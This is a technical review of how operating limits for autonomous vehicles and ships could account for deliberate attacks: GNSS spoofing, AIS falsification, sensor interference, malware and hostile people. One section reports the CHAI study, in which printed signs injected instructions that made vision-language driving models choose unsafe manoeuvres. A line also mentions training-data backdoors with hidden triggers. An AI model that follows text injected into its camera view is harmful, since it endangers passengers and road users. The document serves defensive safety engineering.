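# Operational design domains that account for deliberate attack: setting and checking the limits of autonomous vehicles and ships

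## What operating limits are and why attackers undermine them

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers design an automated system. For a road vehicle, these include road type, weather and time of day; for a ship, they include sea area, wind and wave height. The manufacturer claims that the system works safely in those conditions but makes no such claim about others. Outside the ODD, the system should hand over to a person or bring itself to a state of tolerable risk. Engineers developed the concept with rain, darkness and worn lane markings in mind. It fits less well when someone deliberately sends the vehicle a false signal.

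### Limits for road vehicles

Most later work starts from the definition in J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International (2021). J3016 defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

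J3016 also defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Levels 3 to 5, the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis are called an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can reach a safe stop by itself. Only Level 5 has no ODD limits, so a lower level means little unless the ODD is stated with it. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, because walls keep out traffic and weather. A vehicle that may drive only on one military base, by day and at up to 25 mph, has a harder ODD than the airport shuttle but a far easier one than a city taxi.

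*Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) sorts ODD attributes into three groups. Scenery elements are the fixed parts of the surroundings, such as roads, junctions, signs and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are moving things, including the vehicle itself. The limits should be as precise as the system's abilities require. If an ADS can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, its ODD should give that figure. Limits can also depend on each other, as when a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain.

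The industry body ASAM, which is developing a machine-readable language for ODDs, gives the example of low-speed shuttles on predefined urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists. A short ODD for such a shuttle could look like this (the rain figure is ISO's, the other values are illustrative):

| Attribute group | Limits |
|---|---|
| Scenery elements | One predefined urban route inside a geofence (a boundary on a digital map); speed limit on the route 30 km/h or lower |
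| Environmental conditions | Daylight; rain below 2.5 mm/h; no snow; visibility at least 150 m; data link and satellite position available |
| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians, cyclists and passenger cars may be present; shuttle's own speed at most 20 km/h |

All of these conditions must hold at the same time. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats each condition in such a list as a statement that is true or false at a given time and place. He criticizes SAE International for never defining "operating condition". He treats the ODD as a subset of the operational domain, which is all the surroundings in which vehicles travel. ISO similarly distinguishes the ODD from the real conditions in which a vehicle will operate, and concedes that no practical ODD covers everything that can happen there.

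### Limits for ships

Ship rules use two terms where road standards use one. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, defines both in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The IMO invited governments to put this non-mandatory code into effect on 1 July 2026. A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. Many will still have people on board, or operators ashore in a remote operations centre (ROC).

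In paragraph 4.26, IMO defines the ODD as "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". This range covers external factors, such as geography and environment, and internal events, such as component failure. The maritime term is therefore broader than the one in J3016, which treats system failure separately from an exit from the ODD. Paragraph 4.27 defines the operational envelope (OE) as the description of the ship's operational capabilities and limitations. The OE applies to the whole ship and includes the ODDs of its systems, each of which applies to a single system or function.

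If fog takes a ship's camera system outside its ODD but radar and a human lookout can take over the task, the ship may still be inside its envelope. IMO calls this condition a degraded state. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Rødseth and colleagues proposed an envelope for ships by taking the ODD from automated driving and adding fallbacks and the capabilities of human operators.

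### What the limits are for

An ODD sets the conditions in which a manufacturer claims a vehicle is safe. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, says the manufacturer must then show that the vehicle drives safely in those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If it can't show this, the manufacturer can narrow the conditions until the evidence is sufficient.

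Engineers also derive test scenarios from the ODD. ISO calls for these to cover operation inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including attempts to switch the system on where it should not activate. The same ODD defines permitted use. A city council can write an ODD into a contract for a shuttle service, and an authority can compare the roads or waters in an application with the conditions the manufacturer has claimed.

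During operation, the ODD determines when normal driving has to end. A part of the system called the ODD monitor compares current conditions with the limits. A limit can allow a difficult condition for a short time. For example, ISO allows a boundary such as "up to two minutes of heavy rain". SAE International describes a highway feature that uses its map and the vehicle ahead to keep driving through a short stretch of faded lane lines, then asks the human to take over when a later stretch lasts too long.

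When the monitor finds that the system cannot stay within its limits, the system begins fallback, a predefined response that ends in a stop or another state of tolerable risk. For road vehicles, SAE International calls this end state a minimal risk condition, such as a vehicle standing on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. If a human takes over, they may keep driving instead. For ships, IMO uses the term predefined fallback state, which a MASS enters when it cannot stay within its envelope. IMO uses the term unsafe state for a system that is outside its envelope because of degraded performance but has not entered a fallback state.

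The system can therefore respond to reaching a boundary only if the monitor detects it. ISO 34503 explains why monitoring is necessary, but the requirements for monitoring are outside its scope.

### How an attack differs from weather

The clearest comparison is between fog and a forged position signal. Vehicles and ships find their position with global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. The signals come from satellites orbiting at around 20,000 km and are weak on arrival, which makes them easy to interfere with. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) distinguishes two forms of deliberate interference. Jamming drowns out the genuine signal with a stronger one, so the receiver cannot work out its position. Spoofing replaces the genuine signal with a convincing false one, so the receiver computes a wrong position, speed or time. Three UN agencies,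 including the IMO, have expressed "grave concern" about the increase in both.

An adversarial input is a sign, object, signal or other input that someone creates to make a perception or decision system produce a wrong output. Spoofed signals are one example, and doctored road signs are another.

When fog settles on the shuttle's route, the camera images lose contrast, measured visibility falls below 150 m, and the monitor starts the fallback. The operator knows from weather records roughly how many mornings a year this will happen. A spoofer can disrupt the camera images, the visibility measurement, the monitor's response and the operator's estimate.

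*The attacker chooses the time and place*, and can wait until a vehicle is least able to cope. Fog occurs regardless of how well the vehicle can cope, and engineers rely on this when they weight test results by how often a situation occurs, one of the uses that ASAM foresees for a formal ODD. They cannot get such a weight for an attack from weather records. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, note that likelihood is harder to estimate for threats than for accidents, and suggest using opportunity and access as indicators instead.

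The timing of an attack can matter because a driving model may tolerate less disturbance in some manoeuvres than in others. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested an NVIDIA driving model on 1,996 recorded clips under eight preset disturbances, including fog, darkening and four strengths of image noise. It counted a noise level as safe if the error in the planned path grew by less than 15 percent. The limit was 50 across all clips. Four of the six manoeuvre categories with enough clips tolerated the maximum of 70, but steering around an obstacle to the right was safe only up to 30, a figure that rests on seven clips and is only a hint. The paper calls its disturbances "attacks", but all eight were fixed in advance and applied to every clip alike. An overall limit is a reasonable starting point for such noise. If an attacker can wait until the vehicle has to squeeze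 past a parked van, however, the limit for the weakest manoeuvre is the relevant one.

*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) separates targeted spoofing, which gives one receiver a false track chosen by the attacker, from non-targeted spoofing, which disrupts service more broadly. To a passing ship, non-targeted spoofing can resemble a local hazard such as bad weather. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched the reported tracks of more than 367,000 vessels for physically impossible movements that many ships in an area showed at once. In data from about ten weeks around the turn of 2025, they found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of GPS spoofing. One was at the place in the Red Sea where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground some months later. An area limit in an ODD could keep ships out of known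 hotspots, much as it keeps them out of ice, but it would not protect a ship that a spoofer targets elsewhere.

*The attacker can hide the condition from the sensors that should report it.* Thick fog usually shows in the camera image. Jamming is also detectable because the position disappears, and the navigation system can then switch to another mode, such as inertial sensors that track the vehicle's own motion. During spoofing, however, the receiver still appears to work. The shuttle's ODD requires that a satellite position be available, and a forged position satisfies that requirement. The geofence is also a limit on position, so a monitor that relies on the receiver would check the forged coordinates and detect no violation even if the shuttle had left its route.

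Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), so a spoofed ship also passes its false position on to its neighbours, as Raymaker and colleagues describe. They attribute the grounding of the *MSC Antonia* in May 2025 to spoofing; the 75,000-ton ship was stuck for more than five weeks. In IMO's terms, an autonomous ship in the same situation could be in an unsafe state while its own monitor reports normal operation.

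Some natural conditions cause sensor errors too. Signals that bounce off buildings or a coastline produce wrong positions without warning. Those errors are typically metres, while spoofing at sea can shift a ship's reported position by kilometres. More important for designing a monitor, reflections aren't deliberate. An engineer can survey where they occur and allow for them, but can hardly do the same for an attacker who is trying to stay below the alarm threshold.

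Attackers can adapt to published limits. Publishing a visibility limit of 150 m has no effect on fog, but publishing a limit for disagreement between two position sources lets an attacker learn how large a disagreement the system tolerates. These figures can't all be kept secret, because ISO requires objective boundaries and says drivers and dispatchers should be able to understand them. Safety certification has the same problem on a larger scale. It requires a transparent argument that the system is safe, and Johnson and Kelly warn that this argument gives attackers a "clear blueprint" of the weaknesses.

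Attackers also adapt to repairs. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) reports recent work on spoofing that changes slowly to evade receivers that cross-check satellite signals against motion sensors. Authenticating the signals helps, but most receivers do not yet support it, and an attacker can still record and replay genuine signals. A spoofing test from 2024 may therefore miss techniques in use by 2026, while a rain test from 2024 still holds if the vehicle has not changed.

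### Safety, security and the missing attacker

Engineers have long divided these matters between two disciplines: safety, which deals with harm from faults and conditions such as a brake failure or black ice, and security, which deals with intentional harm. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes how each developed with its own regulation, standards and engineering culture. In Johnson and Kelly's comparison, safety engineers assume random, unintentional failures and a benevolent operator, and they value openness. Security engineers assume intelligent opponents whose methods evolve quickly, and they regard hiding information as a legitimate control. The two groups often work in separate buildings or departments, with far fewer people in security.

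The ODD comes from the safety side, and published descriptions of it reflect that. ISO's examples of interference zones include streets between tall buildings, overhead wires and dense foliage. In *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) give a deliberately broad list of factors that designers overlook, from the slope of the road to how current the map is. The list includes electromagnetic interference but doesn't mention people who cause it intentionally. When the list appeared on a blog that asked what was missing, a reader suggested adding a threat assessment.

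A forged position or a doctored sign is both a safety problem and a security problem. An attacker can use either without breaking into the vehicle's computers, so controls against intrusion may have no effect. Because the harm is intended, the statistics of ordinary operation do not apply either. The 2020 notes conclude that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, is incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security. IMO moves in this direction in the MASS Code, which names safety risks and security risks separately but calls for both to be identified and mitigated throughout the life of the software.

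Besides the usual conditions, the limits in an adversarially-aware ODD would state which attacks the system withstands, which it must detect and leave normal operation for, and which other controls have to keep out. For the shuttle, the limits could add that it continues for a fixed time when jamming removes the satellite position, that it stops when the satellite position and the other sensors disagree by more than a set distance, and that locks and access controls, not the driving software, protect its maintenance port.

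This is a proposal, not an established standard. J3016, ISO 34503 and the MASS Code all define an ODD without it, so a manufacturer can leave attacks out of the ODD without contradicting any of the three definitions. It also differs from the "Security ODD" in *SecODD* (2026), which borrows the ODD concept from driving to limit what an automated cyber-defence agent may do on a company's network, for example which machines it may isolate and when.

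## Attacks that reach autonomous vehicles and vessels

Deciding which attacks an ODD should cover first requires a list of the attacks that can reach the vehicle or ship. Sorting that list by what the attacker interferes with shows what access the attacker needs and which part of the system will go wrong. Six channels cover most known cases: objects and markings that the sensors pick up, position and time signals from satellites, traffic data that others broadcast, the link to a remote operator, onboard software and its updates, and the behaviour of people nearby.

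For road vehicles, nearly all the evidence on these channels comes from laboratories, where researchers show a model edited photographs, run a driving system in a simulator or put a printed sign in front of a small robot. For ships, most of it comes from vessels in service, nearly all of them crewed, hundreds of which had wrong reported positions. Field trials, in which researchers stage an attack on a full-size vehicle or ship, would fill the gap, but none of the recent results below comes from one. Laboratory success rates measure how well a method works under chosen conditions, not how often anyone uses it. Incident counts show that interference happens, but seldom who caused it or what the equipment on board registered.

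*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) reviews 237 papers published up to May 2025. Of these, 49 dealt with attacks on vision models in general and 19 with attacks on autonomous systems. Someone searching the literature to set a vehicle's operating limits will therefore find many attacks on image classifiers and far fewer results about vehicles.

### Objects, markings and text in view of the sensors

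An attacker can change what a camera or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detects without touching the vehicle. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that alter the surroundings from attacks that send a signal straight into a sensor. Altered surroundings include marks on the road that mislead lane detection, patterns projected onto signs or walls, and clothing that makes a detector miss a pedestrian or label them as something else. Direct signals include laser light that adds false objects to the lidar data or removes real ones, and infrared light, sound or electromagnetic interference aimed at a camera. The driving system keeps working with false information, such as an empty road where a pedestrian is standing. The attacker needs a place beside the route or a line of sight to the sensor.

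A newer type of attack through the camera uses written text. Some developers use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, to interpret a scene and propose the next manoeuvre. Such a model also reads any words in the camera image and may follow them as instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with only a sign. They assumed that the attacker cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software, but knows roughly what the scene will look like and what instructions the developer gave the model, and can try out signs on the same model beforehand.

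In the physical test, one small robotic car blocked another, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers took photographs with the blocked car's camera, varying the lighting and position, and two general-purpose models chose a command for each photograph. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the dangerous command to proceed in about 4 percent of cases. A printed sign on the blocking car raised this to 88 percent, and a sign beside the route raised it to 92.5 percent. For InternVL, a smaller model with downloadable weights, the rate was 17 percent without a sign, 54 percent with one on the blocking car and 42 percent with one beside the route.

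GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and a possible crash, then gave the sign as the reason for moving forward. Better obstacle detection would not have helped, because the model had already detected the obstacle.

Burbano and colleagues also tested their signs on road scenes they had not used to design them. The share of answers that matched the attacker's aim rose from 2 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, but only from 33 to 51 percent for InternVL. A specifier who receives an attack success rate should therefore also ask for the error rate without the attack. InternVL was already wrong a third of the time without the attack, so its 51 percent alone does not show how well it resists the signs.

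Both models were off-the-shelf products without special training for driving, and both are older than the models available in late 2026. The robot figures are also for single commands, which a separate emergency brake might override in a real car. In the one test where the model's choices controlled a moving vehicle, a simulated drone had to pick a roof to land on. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other one, which was covered in debris. With the sign in place, it chose the debris-covered roof in 92 percent of runs.

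Roadside text can mislead a vehicle even when nobody intends an attack. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two edited street scenes in which a model was given six camera views and told to drive ahead. In one scene, a billboard read "TURN RIGHT" and the model's output was a right turn. In the other, a sign read "Road Closed" and the output was to drive on. These single examples give no success rate, but they suggest that a vehicle with this weakness could misread any roadside text, whoever put it there. An ODD could therefore treat such text as part of the scenery. Disabling text reading would have a drawback, because, as Burbano and colleagues point out, road workers hold up signs with safety-critical information, which autonomous vehicles already struggle to interpret.

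Other attacks use patterns that carry no readable message. *PhysPatch* (2025) tested such patches in driving scenes by giving three models a multiple-choice question about what a moving car should do next. The attack succeeded in 38.5 percent of cases with LLaVA-v1.6-13B, 37.4 percent with GPT-4o and 23.3 percent with QVQ-Plus. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 30 percent improvement over earlier attacks on its own measures. This figure only compares attacks, so a specifier cannot use it to estimate how often a vehicle would go wrong.

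Curran and colleagues found this problem throughout research on attacks against sensors. Some studies count a wrong label as success, others count getting past a popular defence, and few examine whether the error makes the vehicle move dangerously. The effect on movement matters most for an ODD, because a wrong label on one camera frame may disappear when the system combines several frames and sensors.

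An ODD monitor would classify most of these inputs as ordinary, because dirt on the road, a poster on a van and a pedestrian in a patterned coat all fall within the scenery and dynamic elements that an urban ODD permits. But a strong light or other interference that blinds a sensor resembles glare or a sensor fault, so a monitor built for those conditions has some chance of catching it.

### Satellite position and time

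Jamming and spoofing can disrupt a ship's clocks and radar as well as its position. GPS synchronizes ships' clocks and keeps their radar equipment's timing steady, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). In an advisory of 11 March 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center gave crews the common advice to check their GPS position against radar ranges and visual bearings (JMIC (2026)). A specifier who builds the same check into an autonomous ship should find out how its radar performs without GPS time, because the radar may not be fully independent of GPS.

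The attacker needs a transmitter within radio range but doesn't need access to the vehicle. Raymaker and colleagues calculate that a transmitter on land can reach ships 26 to 64 km away, depending on the height of both antennas, and that an airborne one covers a wider area. Many ships receive only the original civilian GPS signal. According to the Austin laboratory, this signal is simple to jam or spoof with freely available tools.

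Most of the public record of such interference comes from ships, because analysts can search their AIS tracks for impossible movements. Windward, a maritime intelligence company, and Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* base their counts on vessel tracking. JMIC combines open-source monitoring with reports from shipping. In mid-November 2026, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) gave a daily figure for the Strait of Hormuz. The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 accounts for the steep rise in interference that year.

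| Period | Area | Ships affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2024 to early February 2025 | Worldwide | 2,663, in 17,936 episodes | Raymaker and colleagues |
| Same | Black Sea | 902 to 2,297, depending on the threshold | Raymaker and colleagues |
| Same | Israel and the Red Sea | 58 to 1,002, depending on the threshold | Raymaker and colleagues |
| July to September 2025 | Worldwide | About 11,600 | Windward |
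| October to December 2025 | Worldwide | About 6,700, with 57 percent of events in the Middle East Gulf | Windward |
| 28 February to 7 March 2026 | Middle East Gulf and Gulf of Oman | 2,694, in 3,719 incidents | Lloyd's List |
| 7 March 2026 alone | Same | 559 | Lloyd's List |
| 7 March 2026 alone | Middle East Gulf | More than 1,650 | Windward |
| 24 hours to 11 March 2026 | Gulf region | Several hundred, in more than 600 events | JMIC |
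| November 2026 | Near the Strait of Hormuz | Up to 1,000 a day | Harding |

The two figures for 7 March differ by a factor of three, probably because the analysts include different types of ship or set different thresholds. These numbers are therefore useful for orders of magnitude and for trends within one source, but they should not go into a risk calculation as measured rates.

Several reports also use "jamming" for interference that must have been at least partly spoofing, since the ships reported false positions instead of none. For example, Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) applies the term to a May 2026 incident in which tracking data showed about 120 ships in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots. The distinction matters because an ODD has to treat a false position differently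 from a missing one.

Some false positions are easy to reject. A chart would show that the ships near Abu Dhabi could not be at their reported positions. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes a more plausible case, in which ships off the Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, where many ships in those waters do go. Raymaker and colleagues found straight-line shifts in 14 of their 31 hotspots and circles in 11. In one hotspot near Israel, ships jumped to a small area beside an airport in Jordan, and the other five showed no clear pattern.

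Anyone setting a time limit for sailing without satellite position needs to know how long interference lasts. The median episode in the winter of 2024–25 lasted 40 minutes, and 71 percent ended within an hour, although the study excluded episodes shorter than 30 minutes. In the first days of the 2026 war, a typical incident lasted seven to eight hours, according to Lloyd's List. A ship that could hold its course on inertial sensors for an hour would have managed most of the earlier episodes but few of the later ones.

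Interference also varied within the year. By 7 April, JMIC described it as sporadic and localised, with a marked drop in the Arabian Gulf since mid-March. JMIC's July advisory included reports of elevated interference near Yanbu, on the Red Sea, and in September JMIC still recorded recurring interference in the Arabian Gulf. By mid-November, when Harding gave the figure of up to 1,000 ships a day, shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, but an uncrewed ship has nobody on board to use those methods. Because the affected areas change, a specifier who draws an exclusion area on a chart would need to state how often to update it.

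A list of war zones would miss some areas where ships' positions appear to be spoofed. Raymaker and colleagues found five hotspots in the North Sea and Baltic, and two of them stayed active for at least a week without a break. They grade all five as newly identified, meaning that the pattern across ships is strong evidence of spoofing but they had no outside report to confirm it. They did find the hotspot near Copenhagen again in separate data from the Danish Maritime Authority. On 31 December 2024, the reported positions of almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico jumped north–south and east–west at the same time, and public American data show the same event. Off California, seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach made radio calls during an episode late on 29 January 2026. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) presents the episode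 as a warning to the industry.

These counts leave out the attack that should most worry the designer of an autonomous ship, one that moves a single ship a few hundred metres, enough to put it on a shoal beside a channel. Raymaker and colleagues detect interference only if it lasts at least 30 minutes, affects many ships at once, and either shifts reported positions by more than 5 km or produces impossible speeds or positions on land. They set the threshold high to avoid false alarms, and call their totals a lower bound.

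The public record is thinner for road vehicles because cars do not send their positions to a shared worldwide archive. A shuttle that drives past a jammer may log only a lost signal, as it would in a tunnel.

### What is known about the MSC Antonia

The grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* is the main case in which analysts link a false position to physical harm. The ship was sailing from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan to Jeddah on 10 May 2025 when it left its course and ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Nobody was injured. The ship's AIS record shows large jumps in position, and Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that one placed the ship about 80 km inland.

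Five days after the grounding, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reported an analysis by Steve Bomgardner, an executive at the tracking company Pole Star Global. After reviewing the data, Bomgardner concluded that fake signals had given the crew inaccurate positions. "Confirms" is a strong word for an analysis from outside the ship, and Inside GNSS refers to the spoofing as suspected.

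Raymaker and colleagues later found stronger evidence that the false signals existed. In January 2025, ships near Port Sudan had jumped onto straight false tracks whose latitude matched that of the *MSC Antonia*'s false track to five decimal places. The bulk carrier *Charmous* did so on 21 January, and at least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same shift at overlapping times. A faulty receiver on the *MSC Antonia* could not have caused the same pattern on other ships months earlier.

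There is good evidence that the *MSC Antonia* encountered spoofing and broadcast false positions before it grounded, but it is less certain that spoofing caused the grounding. A ship's crew also has radar, charts and a view from the bridge, and tracking data cannot show which of these they relied on, whether an alarm sounded or what else went wrong. No official investigation report seems to be public. Because people were navigating, the case is also of little use for predicting how an automated system would behave.

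### AIS and vehicle-to-vehicle messages

If AIS data are false, an autonomous ship's traffic picture may show a nearby vessel in the wrong place, show one that does not exist, or leave one out.

A neighbouring ship may itself be a victim of spoofing. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains that an experienced crew on a single ship may get through the strait by sight, but when every ship broadcasts a false position, "it's just chaos on your electronic chart display", in the words of the lab's Todd Humphreys. An attacker can cause this without reaching the autonomous ship's own receiver.

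In other cases, a nearby ship falsifies its own position. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 ships under sanctions that probably did this. One was the tanker *Hyperion*, which appeared at false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual. The operators of these ships want to deceive distant regulators and commodity trackers, since anyone nearby can see where the ships are. An autonomous ship nearby can
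 also see them, but only if it gives its radar and cameras precedence over AIS when they disagree. The attacker needs only to control the transponder on their own ship.

Missing data are harder to interpret. The IMO requires AIS on passenger ships and on vessels above 300 gross tons, so many small boats do not carry it, and some larger ships switch it off in dangerous waters. The Austin laboratory estimated that more than 100 untracked vessels moved through the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. False data can also have innocent explanations. Raymaker and colleagues had to filter out faulty transmitters and identity numbers shared by several ships, because both can produce tracks that no ship could sail.

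On land, vehicle-to-vehicle messages serve a similar purpose. A car can broadcast its position and speed, or warn that it is braking hard. An attacker could send a false braking warning or jam a real one. The attacker needs a radio nearby and, if receivers check digital signatures, a valid credential or control of a genuine vehicle. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues name communication between vehicles as a possible target. The main reason to include it in an inventory is its similarity to AIS, which has a long record of false data in normal service.

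### The remote-operation link

A ship controlled from an ROC and a robotaxi that asks a remote helper for guidance both depend on a radio or satellite link. Jamming the link cuts the vehicle off from its operator. Slowing it has the less obvious effect of making the operator act on outdated information. An attacker who gets into the link or the operator's computers could also alter that information or send false commands. Jamming requires a transmitter in range of the vehicle or the relay it uses. Altering data takes much more, such as a stolen account, a compromised terminal or an accomplice inside the ROC.

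There is little direct evidence of what an autonomous ship does when an attacker takes over its link during a voyage. Raymaker and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations against ships' satellite terminals, communication systems and control systems. Those demonstrations show weaknesses in individual systems, but they do not measure how an autonomous ship responds to such an attack.

JMIC's advisory of March 2026 lists GNSS interference, AIS anomalies and communications disruption together among the most credible risks in the Gulf. Conflict is the common cause, so all three can affect the same ship at the same time. This matters if a ship is designed to ask the ROC for help when its position is doubtful. A designer who treats loss of position and loss of the link as independent, and multiplies their probabilities, will greatly underestimate the probability of losing both in those waters.

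Voice radio is part of this channel too. JMIC told crews to be cautious about unusual calls on VHF, the radio that ships use to speak to each other and to authorities, and to verify who is calling. An operator ashore who answers VHF calls for the ship also has to judge whether a caller is genuine, but with less information.

An attack that cuts or slows the link to a remote operator looks the same as poor coverage, which every ODD for remote operation already has to allow for. False commands look like real ones unless the system can check their source.

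### Onboard software and updates

An attacker inside the vehicle's software can in principle cause any of the errors above without putting up a sign or transmitting a signal. Jha, Cui and colleagues demonstrated this early on with a program called RoboTack, described in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020). They ran about 2,000 simulations of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in five traffic scenarios. RoboTack altered the camera images before they reached Apollo so that Apollo would miscalculate the path of one pedestrian or vehicle. For example, a car slowing down ahead could seem to be leaving the lane.

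The attack exploited a normal safety feature. Apollo tracks each object across camera frames with a filter that averages out errors, on the assumption that they scatter randomly around the true position. Small errors in the same direction do not average out. The researchers kept each error within the normal range of sensor noise and kept the attack short, so neither the filter nor the other sensors corrected the errors in time.

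RoboTack succeeded in 84.1 percent of runs with pedestrians and 31.7 percent of those with vehicles. Apollo was less robust at detecting pedestrians than vehicles, so 14 consecutive altered frames could cause an accident with a pedestrian, while an accident with a vehicle took 48.

The program also chose when to attack, and it was far more effective than random attacks. It forced emergency braking in 640 of 851 runs (75.2 percent) and caused accidents in 299 of 568 (52.6 percent). Altering the path of a random object at a random time for a random period forced emergency braking in 3 of 131 runs and caused no accidents. The simulator halted when objects came closer than 4 metres, and the researchers set their safety margin accordingly, so some of the recorded accidents may have been near misses.

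These results describe Apollo as it was in 2020, in simulation, and assume an attacker with the source code and the live camera feed. Apollo's code is public, but for most other systems the attacker would need an insider. To get the camera feed, the attacker would need physical access to the vehicle or a compromised component from a supplier. A passer-by has neither, which is the main difference between this attack and one that uses a printed sign.

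Curran and colleagues describe a later attack showing that the weakness persisted in Apollo 7.0. Malicious firmware changed sensor data as the system ran and caused emergency braking or collisions. In another experiment, recording scene data and playing it back was enough to cause accidents. They also warn that some software modules have more permissions than they need, which lets an attacker who controls a minor component reach an important one.

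An attack may come before the vehicle is built. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues include attacks on training data, which can give a model a hidden fault that appears only when a trigger is in view. Software updates extend this risk throughout the vehicle's life. A false or tampered update could reach a whole fleet at once, whereas an attack using a road sign affects only the vehicles that pass it. The attacker would need the developer's signing keys or access to the systems that build and distribute the software.

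To the vehicle's own systems, an attack like RoboTack looks like ordinary camera detection errors. According to the RoboTack paper, detectors routinely misjudge or miss objects for several frames in a row without any attack. A tampered update can be even harder to notice because it may also change the ODD monitor.

### Hostile people nearby

Hostile people can attack a vehicle even when its sensors are entirely correct, whereas in every other channel something in the system is false or missing. Someone who steps in front of a shuttle really is there, and the shuttle is right to stop. Because a cautious vehicle gives way, an attacker can block it, hold it in a bad place or push it towards another road user. Anyone on the street has the access needed to do this, and people have already immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on them.

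Some people will combine behaviour with deception. For example, Curran and colleagues describe clothing that can make a pedestrian disappear from a detector's output, and Burbano and colleagues imagine an attacker holding up a sign to a police drone.

Hostile behaviour at sea is documented. In its advisory of 24 September 2026, JMIC reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were flying drones over merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, watching selected ships and occasionally hailing them by radio. In the Gulf of Oman, naval forces enforcing a blockade expected ships to answer military queries promptly. An autonomous ship that cannot answer, or answers late, may look suspicious to armed forces. JMIC's March advisory recommended staying 30 nautical miles from all naval vessels in the Eastern Mediterranean to reduce the risk of misidentification. A specifier could put that distance into an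 operational envelope, and such usable figures are rare for this channel.

The same advisories record projectile and drone strikes on merchant ships. An ODD cannot make a cargo ship withstand them, so they matter when deciding whether the ship should sail there.

A hostile driver or boat crew looks like ordinary traffic to the sensors until the pattern of behaviour becomes clear. Researchers can search in simulation for manoeuvres that make a driving system fail, but how often people try them on real roads is mostly unknown.

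### The inventory

In the table, "strong" evidence means recorded effects on many vehicles or ships in service. "Moderate" means measured results from a physical test or from complete driving software in simulation, or a few incidents. "Weak" means tests on images alone, demonstrations on single components, or reasoning by analogy. The grades apply to evidence that the effect occurs. The evidence that harm follows from it is weaker in every row.

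| Channel | Effect on the system | Access the attacker needs | Ordinary condition it resembles | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text on signs | Wrong manoeuvre, with the text as the reason | A place in the camera's view | Advertisements, roadworks signs | Moderate: small robot and edited images |
| Patterns, camouflage and road marks | Missed or mislabelled object, wrong lane position | A place on or beside the route | Dirt, posters, patterned clothing | Weak: mostly images, few results on vehicle movement |
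| Light, sound or other signals aimed at a sensor | False or missing objects, blinded sensor | Line of sight or short range | Glare or a sensor fault, if the sensor is blinded; otherwise none | Moderate: laboratory results |
| GNSS jamming | No position or time | Transmitter within radio range | Tunnel, receiver fault | Strong: ships in service |
| GNSS spoofing | Wrong position or time | Transmitter within radio range | Usually none, because reception seems normal | Strong: ships in service, with one grounding that analysts attribute to it |
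| AIS | Neighbouring ship misplaced, invented or missing | A transponder, or spoofing of other ships | Faulty transponder, small boat without AIS | Strong: ships in service |
| Vehicle-to-vehicle messages | False or missing warning | Nearby radio, and a valid credential if receivers check signatures | Gap in radio reception | Weak: analogy with AIS |
| Remote-operation link | Lost or late operator, false picture or command | Transmitter in range to jam; account, terminal or insider to alter data | Poor coverage | Weak: demonstrations on components |
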